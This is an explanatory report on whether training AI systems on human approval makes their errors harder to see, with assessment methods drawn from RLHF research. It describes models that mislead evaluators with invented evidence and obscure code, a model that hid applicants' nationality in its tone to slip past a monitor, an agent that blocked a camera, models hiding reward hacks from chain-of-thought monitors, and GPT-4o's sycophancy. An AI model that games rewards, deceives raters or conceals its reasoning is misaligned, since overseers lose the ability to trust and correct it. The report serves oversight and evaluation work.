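Feedback can raise the *share* of hazards that are hidden without adding any hidden hazards. Suppose a system's behavior contains 50 visible hazards and 50 hidden ones, and feedback removes 40 of the visible ones. The hidden share rises from 50% to 83%, but the system is safer. So even if most of the remaining hazards are hidden, that doesn't show that training added any. The claim to test is that selecting behavior by approval raises the average hidden hazard above its level before selection.

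### A small model of selection

In this hypothetical model, each candidate behavior has a benefit *b*, a visible hazard *v* and a hidden hazard *h*. The overseer cannot see *h*, so their approval is *b* − *v*, and training picks the candidate with the highest approval.

What happens to *h* depends on its *covariance* with approval, which measures how far the two rise and fall together:

Cov(*h*, approval) = Cov(*h*, *b*) − Cov(*h*, *v*).

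Selection raises *h* if the covariance between approval and hidden hazard is positive, meaning that behaviors with higher approval tend to have more hidden hazard, and lowers *h* if the covariance is negative. This rule holds for any strength of selection if the quantities follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve). For other distributions, it is reliable only for weak selection, which makes better-approved behaviors slightly more common.

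Suppose that *b*, *v* and *h* each have a standard deviation of 1, so that their covariances equal their correlations, and that *b* and *v* are uncorrelated. Approval then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The best of 100 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If *h* has a correlation of 0.5 with benefit and 0.2 with visible hazard, its average change is

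2.51 × (0.5 − 0.2) / √2 ≈ 0.53 standard deviations.

Benefit rises by 1.77 and visible hazard falls by 1.77, so everything the overseer can see improves. Other correlations give different results.

| Correlation of *h* with *b* | Correlation of *h* with *v* | Change in *h* | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.53 | Skipping an unseen precaution saves effort |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.53 | Carelessness causes both kinds of hazard |
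| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | The two effects cancel out |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The hidden hazard is unrelated to anything the overseer sees |

A robot finishes sooner if it doesn't look inside the microwave before switching it on. If overseers like fast robots and can't tell whether the robot looked, their approval favors skipping the check.

Approval disfavors hidden hazards when they come from the same carelessness as visible mistakes. A robot that often bumps into furniture may also be more likely to leave a stove on. If so, overseers who reject clumsy robots also remove some hazards they never noticed, and their approval is useful evidence about safety in general.

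Some hazards, such as a guest's peanut allergy, have nothing to do with how smoothly a robot works, so selecting robots that work smoothly doesn't change the danger.

Selection can do more good than harm even if it raises hidden hazards. Let the true value of a behavior be *b* − *v* − *wh*, where *w* is the weight of the hidden hazard. With correlations of 0.5 and 0.2, selection raises *b* − *v* by about 3.55 and *h* by about 0.53. The true value therefore changes by about 3.55 − 0.53*w*, which is negative once *w* exceeds about 6.7. So selection does net harm only if one standard deviation of hidden hazard does more than about 6.7 times as much harm as one standard deviation of benefit does good. That is unlikely if the hazard is a scratched plate, but plausible if it is a fire.

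The threshold doesn't depend on the number of candidates. Choosing the best of 10,000 instead of 100 would increase the change in *h* from 0.53 to about 0.82, but it would increase approval by the same factor. In this model, stricter selection therefore makes a net gain or loss larger but cannot turn one into the other.

Real training might do so, because the correlations can change as a system discovers new behavior. These three agents, again invented, show how.

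| Agent | Benefit | Visible hazard | Hidden hazard | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Careful everywhere | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Careful only where overseers look | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

If training has produced only the careless agent and the one that is careful everywhere, selecting for approval yields the careful one, and the hidden hazard falls from 3 to 1. Once training also produces an agent that is careful only where overseers look, selecting for approval yields that agent instead, and the hidden hazard rises to 2. An assessor who measured the correlations early in training would therefore have to measure them again later. Each time, someone would have to inspect a sample of behaviors more thoroughly than the overseers do, because the overseers' ratings don't measure *h*.

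### When raters see only part of what happened

In the small model, overseers ignore what they can't see, but real overseers guess about it, as the rater did when interpreting an installation log with no error message. Lang and colleagues include these guesses in their theory of RLHF.

Lang and colleagues assume that a rater forms a belief about what happened and usually prefers the option that seems better under that belief. They call this model of the rater optimistic because real raters are less consistent. They also assume that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, with no random noise, that comparisons are unlimited, and that training finds the behavior with the highest rated value.

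The rater's *overestimation error* is the amount by which the rated value exceeds the true value in a given run, and zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the rated value falls short. Lang and colleagues compare the behavior that RLHF selects with the behavior that is truly best, and define two ways of going wrong:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the average overestimation error is higher and so is the rated value. The system looks better because raters overestimate it more.
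- *Overjustification* means that the average underestimation error is lower and so is the true value. The system gives up something of value to correct a poor impression.

This example uses invented numbers to show how hidden error messages lead to deceptive inflation. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success scores 10 points, and skipping the installation scores 0. A failure scores −5 if the log shows the error and −8 if the assistant hides it, because the user needs longer to find the problem. Attempting the installation with normal logging then averages 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points. Attempting it while hiding any errors averages 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 point, so normal logging is better.

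Suppose a rater who finds nothing in the log about the installation sees a probability *p* that it conceals a failure, and otherwise believes that the assistant never tried. They then value the run at −8*p*. Hiding errors therefore has an average rated value of

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8*p* = 5 − 4*p*.

Raters score hiding errors above the 2.5 points for normal logging if *p* is below 62.5%. At *p* = 25%, the rater values hiding errors at 4 points, but it is really worth 1. Compared with normal logging, the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 3 and the rated value from 2.5 to 4, which is deceptive inflation. A rater with *p* above 62.5% would instead train the assistant to leave the errors in the log.

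But a suspicious rater can cause overjustification. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. A rater who takes this to mean that the assistant skipped the job gives it no credit, so the assistant learns to produce a long log that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, which tells the advisor more but leaves no time to plan the next steps.

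The theorem covers cases in which no behavior has both the highest rated value and the highest true value. The behavior that RLHF selects, which has the highest rated value, must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. To prove this, note that rated value minus true value equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. This difference is larger for the selected behavior than for the truly best one, because the selected behavior has a higher rated value and a lower true value. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

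The theorem doesn't prove that approval increases hidden hazards. Training might produce long logs that waste the user's time but create no danger, and the theorem doesn't cover cases where the ratings pick the best behavior. As in the small model, the result depends on the details, in this case how suspicious the rater is.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A worse behavior can win only if raters overrate it, relative to the best one, by at least the difference in true value between the two. In the installation example, raters overrate the worse behavior by 3 points relative to the best one, and its true value is 1.5 points lower. An assessor can use the inequality to bound the loss. If the raters' average error for any behavior is at most 1 point in either direction, choosing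 by their ratings can lose at most 2 points of true value.

### Correcting for what raters believe

If the problem comes from raters' mistaken beliefs, a learning system could try to account for those beliefs. In four small tests, Lang and colleagues gave a simple learner the correct model of an artificial rater's beliefs. The learner found the best behavior in three tests, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. Standard RLHF found it in none.

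Knowing the reviewer's beliefs is not always enough. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a reviewer who rates blocks of code and doesn't notice that one contains a security flaw. Since the reviewer never knowingly rates a flaw, the ratings contain no information about how bad the reviewer considers flaws. They are equally consistent with a reviewer who hates security flaws and one who loves them, so a system that learns from the ratings could end up rewarding flaws.

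One detected flaw can solve this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two blocks contain the same flaw and are identical in every other relevant respect. The reviewer notices the flaw in one block and rates that block −40, but misses it in the other and rates that block 10. A learner with a record of what the reviewer noticed can infer that the flaw is worth −50 points and correct the second rating to −40. So it might help to give reviewers a few cases in which they are sure to notice the hazard.

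The correction requires knowing that the second block has a flaw and that the reviewer missed it. Anyone who could reliably find this out could reject the code directly. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could describe the behavior and the reviewer's beliefs, but they don't test this.

Li and colleagues argue that beliefs specified by hand don't transfer to open-ended work. They train a second model, a monitor, to look for deception in the full record of an agent's actions, and a separate verifier checks the monitor's accusations before the agent loses any reward. In theory, if the verifier is perfect, deception leaves the agent worse off when the expected penalty exceeds what it gains by misleading its evaluator. In a role-playing test with small language models, the method outperformed the best alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception. But the monitor can use only the record,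 so it would miss a full cup that no sensor had detected.

### When the objective leaves something out

Overseers can also miss a hazard because their rating form omits it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study objectives that leave out something people value. In their model, the world has several attributes, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. A robot increases a score that counts only some of the attributes.

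Their example is a website that ranks content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the score counts only revenue and engagement quality. The total value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. Shifting resources toward revenue and engagement can help everyone at first, since the total peaks at 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the score can still rise past that point, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at zero, which lowers the total to 14.1.

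Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the system could still raise its score by taking resources from it. They also prove that total value eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. First, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for any given value, the achievable states above it must form a closed and bounded (*compact*) set. The second condition roughly means that a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad.

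The theorem assumes that resources are limited, so that improving any attribute uses some of them up. Under that assumption, if the omitted attribute is freedom from hidden hazards, the theorem seems to confirm the worst fears about approval. At the limit, a robot can check the microwave only by giving up something that the overseer counts. This is the case in which skipping a precaution saves effort. A careless system far from the limit can become both safer and more useful, as the careless agent in the table did. According to NeurIPS's summary of its reviews, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), there was already concern when the paper came out about whether its results apply to real settings.

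In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects to the compactness condition on two grounds. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and in reality the attribute may not be able to fall that far. In Neth's example, two goods each have a lowest level of zero, and only the first counts toward the score. Maximizing the first good leads to a total of about 4.25, which is a loss if both goods start at 3 but a small gain if both start at 2. The condition is also too strong because it excludes any situation with a limit to how bad things can get.

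Neth proposes a replacement condition called *Actual Balance*. It requires that some attribute omitted from the score is now above its lowest level, and that every achievable state where that attribute is at its lowest is worse than the present. Under this condition, maximizing the score eventually makes things worse than they are today.

An assessor can apply this to a particular precaution. Suppose a kitchen robot now usually checks the microwave for metal. If no achievable gain in speed or tidiness would justify never checking, Actual Balance holds. Harm then follows in the long run if the robot's score gives no credit for checking and checking always lowers that score, though the theorem doesn't establish how soon.

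The remedies are harder to apply to hazards than to websites. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the omitted attributes constant or regularly updating the score to reflect what matters most at the time. Neth replies that both require measuring things people left out because they were difficult to measure. Another response to flawed objectives, listed in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), is to limit how strongly a system optimizes. Neth's version is to stop when things start getting worse. This assumes that people can at least tell the direction of change, but with a hidden hazard they may see steady improvement until the accident.

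### Approving each step in advance

Another argument is that approval can be safer than other rewards, as long as overseers give it before they see the results. Paul Christiano proposed a version of this in 2014. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues developed it into a training method at Google DeepMind in *MONA* (2025).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. A system can therefore learn a plan whose early steps make sense only because of a later payoff, even if no overseer understands the connection. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward and the overseer's prediction of how useful it will be. The overseer may think far ahead but must not base the prediction on the observed outcome. A step whose purpose the overseer doesn't understand then earns no credit for its later payoff, so training shouldn't teach elaborate plans for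 getting around oversight.

In one experiment, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

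With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, then used the difference to decide. The monitor almost never objected. The model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

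In a simpler simulation, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned several steps ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both blocks into the hole, but the agent trained with MONA did not.

The protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the hidden use of nationality returned. But a system trained without outcomes will miss good strategies that its overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues think such a system would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn a move as surprising as the one AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol.

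The example of the box and the cup is a hard test for the argument. The overseer understands the action but wrongly thinks the cup is empty, so in advance they give 10 points to placing the box at A, beside the cup, and 7 to placing it at B. MONA therefore trains the robot to choose A, whereas a reward that counted spills would eventually teach it to choose B. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't help when a single action can earn undeserved approval.

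Now suppose the overseer can see the water, but the robot can first put a napkin holder in front of the cup. The overseer sees no point in this and gives it −1. Once the cup is hidden, the overseer assumes it is empty and gives A 10 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the approvals, so the robot learns to hide the cup and choose A, which totals 9 points, rather than go straight to B for 7. Under MONA, moving the napkin holder gets only its own −1, so the robot leaves it alone. The overseer sees the water and gives A 0 points, and the robot chooses B.

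| What the robot's reward depends on | The overseer wrongly thinks the cup is empty | The robot can hide a full cup |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step in advance | Chooses A | Chooses B |
| Total approval over all steps | Chooses A | Hides the cup and chooses A |
| Measured results, including spills | Learns to choose B | Learns to choose B |

Approval in advance therefore protects against systems that take several steps to change what the overseer sees, but it doesn't give the overseer facts they lacked from the start. Training on approval of each step still selects for steps that look good to the overseer, so it can favor a hidden hazard if skipping a precaution makes a step look better. The robot also has an incentive to convince the overseer that its next action is good. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this problem can get worse if the agent is allowed to explain its action before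 the overseer judges it.

Measured results do best in the table only because the spill is easy to detect and tolerable during training. At a 10% risk, the robot's first spill comes, on average, on its tenth delivery, and in a real kitchen each spill could give someone an electric shock. If the danger is a security flaw, an attack may come months after training, so the results measured during training would look as good as the overseer expected.

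Farquhar and colleagues contrast their method with a 2025 proposal by Liang, Hu and others, in which overseers see a simulated outcome before rating an action. Simulation avoids real spills, and it could correct the overseer's mistake about the cup if it included the fact that the cup was full. But a simulator that used the overseer's description of the table would show the robot knocking over an empty cup.

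## Testing whether training has made errors harder to see

Training on approval can raise or lower hidden hazards, depending on how they correlate with what overseers like. Theory therefore can't settle what a particular round of training did, but an assessor can compare the system before and after it:

1. Choose tasks with known answers, such as programming problems with a thorough set of tests. The answers must not come from the overseers whose judgment is in question.
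2. Have both versions of the system do the tasks.
3. Give the outputs to evaluators who resemble the real overseers and have the same time and tools. They should not know which version produced an output, and nobody should judge the same task twice.
4. For each version, record separately how many outputs are correct, how many the evaluators approve, and how many of the incorrect ones they approve (the false approval rate).

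In the following invented example, training raises approval from 60% to 70% in three different ways. The evaluators approve 80% of correct answers throughout.

| | Correct | Approved | False approval rate | Approved errors per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| After: more answers are correct | 75% | 70% | 40% | 10 |
| After: errors are harder to see | 50% | 70% | 60% | 30 |
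| After: both | 70% | 70% | 47% | 14 |

Approval rates alone would show the same ten-point gain in every case. But if training only made errors more convincing, users would get 30 approved errors instead of 20. If it also made answers more accurate, errors would be harder to see, but users would get fewer of them. The last column is worth recording too.

The false approval rate can also rise without any error becoming more convincing, because training may remove mostly obvious errors and leave a larger share of subtle ones. An assessor can avoid this by calculating the rate only on tasks that both versions of the model got wrong.

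### An experiment with reading questions and programs

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on two small language models, using about 150 hours of human evaluation. They tested whether ordinary training on human preferences would teach a model to mislead people when nobody had designed it to.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question to look at the passage and the argument and decide which answer was right. The correct answers came from people who had read without a time limit.

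The programming task came from APPS, a set of problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

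Wen and colleagues trained the models with three different rewards:

- **Reading, task-specific:** a reward model that predicted how people had judged answers and arguments for the same kind of question.
- **Reading, general:** a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two chatbots.
- **Programming:** a point for any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

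The programming reward was a substitute for human ratings, which were too few to train a reward model. In a pilot study, the students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated with their judgments at 0.59, close to the correlation between different students' judgments (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with their judgments at only 0.49.

All three rewards made the outputs more popular, while correctness barely changed.

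| Reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The false approval rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task, with the task-specific reward, and by 18.3 points on the programming task. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it did not rise merely because training had removed the easy errors.

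After the task-specific training, evaluators were wrong about 58.5% of the reading answers, which is worse than random guessing. The scoring accounts for part of this error rate, because the researchers treated "not sure" as disagreement with the model, so it was scored as a mistake when the model was right.

If correctness stayed the same, these figures also imply that the extra approvals were of wrong answers. Approving a wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the evaluators' error rate, while rejecting a correct one lowers the approval rate and raises the error rate. The change in approved errors is therefore half the sum of the two rises, and the change in approved correct answers is half their difference (approval minus error rate). For programs, that gives (14.3 + 14.4) / 2 ≈ 14 more approved errors per 100 programs and no more approved correct ones. For the task-specific reading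 reward, it gives about 11 more approved errors and 5 fewer approved correct answers.

The evaluators were no less careful with the trained model. They used their full three minutes on reading questions for both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

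In a comparison run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false approval rate rose much less than in the main experiment. This suggests that the gap between the reward and the truth caused the problem, since the same training method did much less damage with an accurate reward.

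### How the errors changed

On reading questions, both the original and the trained model made up evidence, but the trained model did so more convincingly. The original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it could begin by defending answer A and end by defending B. The trained model argued consistently for its wrong answer. In one case it invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator accepted the answer because the "statement and statistics" pointed to it.

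The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. It also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Evaluators couldn't follow the code, so they relied on their own simple tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the full set of tests, and an evaluator who read it noticed that it missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but it passed all three tests its evaluator wrote, and the evaluator approved it.

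Out-of-bounds errors were one of the signs evaluators used to recognize bad programs. Those signs disappeared while the programs stayed wrong, so a drop in errors that would normally be good news made bad programs harder to spot. An assessor can look for this by listing the cues reviewers rely on and checking whether each still separates good outputs from bad ones after training.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. On the model trained with the two-test reward, the probe did little better than guessing. A similar probe had ranked pairs of good and bad programs correctly 99.3% of the time on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A detector that works on deliberately planted misbehavior may therefore fail on errors that ordinary training has made more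 convincing.

### How far the result reaches

The models were LLaMA-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, each with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Both are far weaker than current models. A stronger model can answer more questions correctly, which reduces the incentive to mislead, but it can probably also argue better for a wrong answer. The study can't show which effect is larger.

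The reading task may also have given the model an unusually strong incentive to persuade. According to the paper, the model's input during training was the question and the answer options, without the passage. Even with the passage included, LLaMA-2-7B could take in only about 4,000 tokens at a time, less than the average passage. A model that can't read the whole text has little chance of finding the right answer but can still learn to sound convincing. Still, rewarding correct answers did raise correctness, so the model had some room to improve.

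The evaluators also had only three minutes. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour at 250 words per minute, so they had to rely on the argument. This is a poor model of an engineer who spends a day reviewing a change to a car's braking software, but a fairer one of someone who clicks a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer.

A different objection applies to the two-test reward, which gave no credit for handling difficult inputs. Unsurprisingly, the model wrote programs that pass simple tests and fail difficult ones. Wen and colleagues can reply that the students judged programs in much the same way, but the training used no human ratings of programs. The reading experiments are better evidence about RLHF because their reward models learned from people's judgments.

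Each false approval rate is also based on only about 100 wrong outputs, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. For programs, a rough 95% interval for the 18.3-point rise is 5 to 32 points, and with ten evaluators, the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment supports the same explanation in a very different setting, since the robot's wrong-drawer rate barely changed when its reward came from the simulator's own record. The experiment used no human evaluators, so it reproduces the contrast between the two rewards but not the finding about people. No one was in danger in either study, so an assessor who cares about hazards needs to repeat the test with tasks where errors would hurt someone.

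### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI skipped part of this test before it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

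The update made several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably increased sycophancy further because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This assessment is early, and OpenAI published no comparison run without the ratings. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

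Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, although several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' impressions against the good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

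OpenAI had measured approval but not the error in question, because none of its release evaluations tracked sycophancy. It could have built an evaluation from known cases, such as a user who describes a plan to quit a job in anger, or one who states something false and asks for confirmation. If the new version agrees with such users more often than the old one and gets better ratings for it, the higher ratings count against the update.

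GPT-4o is weaker evidence that training makes errors harder to see. The testers' unease and the quick withdrawal suggest that the sycophancy was easy to notice once people looked at the model's behavior as a whole. It was less obvious in a single conversation, where a user may enjoy the agreement and give it a thumbs-up, and any harm comes later, when the user acts on it. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block launches over such problems even when A/B tests look good.

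### Penalties that reach a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text sometimes shows overseers what a model is about to do. It can reveal a *reward hack*, a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that its models often wrote out such plans explicitly, with phrases like "Let's hack", and that a second model could read the reasoning and flag them.

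Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI strongly penalized a model whenever its reasoning mentioned a hack, and found that a model can learn to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. The penalty depends on what the model writes, so the model can avoid it either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it.

Google later came across the same effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's reasoning. It was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

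- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An overseer who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 mentioned. If the total rose by the same 26%, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The much larger fall in vocabulary suggests that the model also described the hacks it still mentioned in fewer or vaguer words. The calculation is approximate because the 26% refers to signs of hacking, not confirmed hacks.

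In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The result concerns an automated penalty, so it is not direct evidence about human raters. But as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the training signal depended on what a grader could see.

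Such accidents have happened elsewhere. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, criticized Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In Anthropic's defense, it noted that the company's safety case did not rely much on readable reasoning. Redwood also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake, but OpenAI has reported accidentally grading the reasoning of several models during training.

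OpenAI's investigation found no clear loss of *monitorability*, the degree to which overseers can tell what a model is doing, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research saw a draft and says in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI revised the text to address Redwood's most important criticisms. The case suggests that a limited amount of this pressure need not do visible damage, but it does not establish how much is safe, and OpenAI expects that enough pressure would make reasoning less informative.

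Reasoning can also become less useful to overseers when nobody penalizes it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning and their ability to control what their reasoning contains when asked. Better pretraining improves the first, and reinforcement learning can increase the second. Both are imperfect indicators, since a model that can control its reasoning may not do so to mislead anyone. Based on the two together, the researchers still expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

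Evidence that an assessor draws from one model's reasoning may therefore not apply to the next model, and may not have been sound even for the first. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at controlling its reasoning, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

### Where feedback has reduced errors

Human feedback has also made models safer. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a model trained on people's example answers and rankings. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, the model it was based on. In tasks where the answer should use only a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

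Raters can recognize an insult and can compare a summary with its source text, so they could penalize these faults during training. However, the figures for made-up information come from human labelers, so they leave out any inventions the labelers missed, and each miss would have counted as an improvement.

The MONA loan experiment, in which approving each step in advance prevented the hidden use of nationality, also provides a way to test for hidden discrimination without relying on how the text reads. Farquhar and colleagues changed an applicant's nationality and checked whether the decision changed.

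| Training | What earned the reward | Could the grader detect the fault? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, programs | Passing two simple tests | Often not | Evaluators approved more errors |
| Wen and colleagues, comparison run | Passing every test | Yes | More correct programs, with a much smaller rise in false approvals |
| Google's small run | No visible shortcuts, among other things | Only if the model mentioned them | More silent hacks |
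| InstructGPT | High human rankings | Usually | Less toxic text |
| MONA, loan decisions | Approval of each step before its outcome | It did not detect the code, but gave no credit for its later payoff | No hidden use of nationality |

The results mostly follow the third column. Feedback reduced the faults that a grader could recognize, and errors became harder to see where a model could earn the same reward by hiding a fault as by avoiding it. MONA is the exception, because it removed the reward for hiding faults without making the grader better at spotting them. OpenAI's accidental grading suggests that the strength of the pressure probably matters too. Five cases with such different tasks can't separate these factors cleanly.

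For each important hazard, an assessor should ask whether the graders could have recognized it during training and whether hiding it would have reduced the system's reward. The before-and-after test should concentrate on hazards for which both answers are no. The same system may need different verdicts for different hazards, because graders who reliably reject insults may still approve insecure code.

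If the false approval rate has risen, the next step is to find out which part of training raised it. The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, so comparing the old and new models could not have identified the cause. The clearest method is to repeat the training with one part changed. Both Wen and colleagues and Google had a comparison run of this kind, but it can be very expensive for a large model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a cheaper starting point, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common. Applying it to false approvals would still require a correctly labeled sample of the model's errors, including those its overseers had approved.

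## Measuring how many hazards reviewers miss

People who judge outputs in an experiment like Wen and colleagues' know they are there to find errors, and errors are common. A code reviewer or safety driver may work for weeks without seeing a dangerous case, so their false approval rate on the job could be quite different. Ordinary records don't contain this rate, but an assessor can measure it by slipping known hazards into the reviewer's normal work and counting how many they approve.

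### Planting known hazards

For decades, airports have measured how often screeners miss threats. Software for *threat image projection* (TIP) inserts a stored image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. It records whether the screener reports the threat and, if so, reveals that the image was fictional. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the system's introduction at American checkpoints. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that many countries now require TIP, and that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

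Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, did the same in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms with known answers, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. Their procedure adapts well to the oversight of AI systems:

1. **Collect dangerous and safe cases with known answers.** Real misses are especially useful. Some of the 50 cancers came from mammograms that a radiologist had originally read as normal, although the cancer was visible in hindsight.
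2. **Make the planted cases look like the others.** Evans and colleagues gave each one a fictitious name and a matching medical history. No radiologist reported recognizing a planted case.
3. **Keep them rare.** The added cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. To plant 200 hazards and keep them at 1% of the total, an assessor needs 20,000 cases.
4. **Make sure that a wrong approval does no harm.** The hospital's system blocked official reports on the planted cases. Someone who plants a flaw in a program must likewise stop it from reaching users if the reviewer accepts it.

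The radiologists had agreed in advance to take part, and requiring that consent is sensible in other workplaces too. In Austin, a remote assistant wrongly cleared a Waymo car to pass a school bus. A planted case for assistants in that job could be a recorded video of a bus with its lights flashing, so that no real car would act on the answer.

### From a count of misses to a risk

Suppose reviewers approve 30 of 200 planted hazards. Their estimated false approval rate is 30/200 = 15%, and a simple 95% interval is

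0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.15 ± 0.05,

or 10% to 20%. With 3 misses out of 20, the estimate would still be 15%, but a suitable interval for such a small sample runs from about 5% to 36%. Even 200 planted hazards without a single miss would be compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5%.

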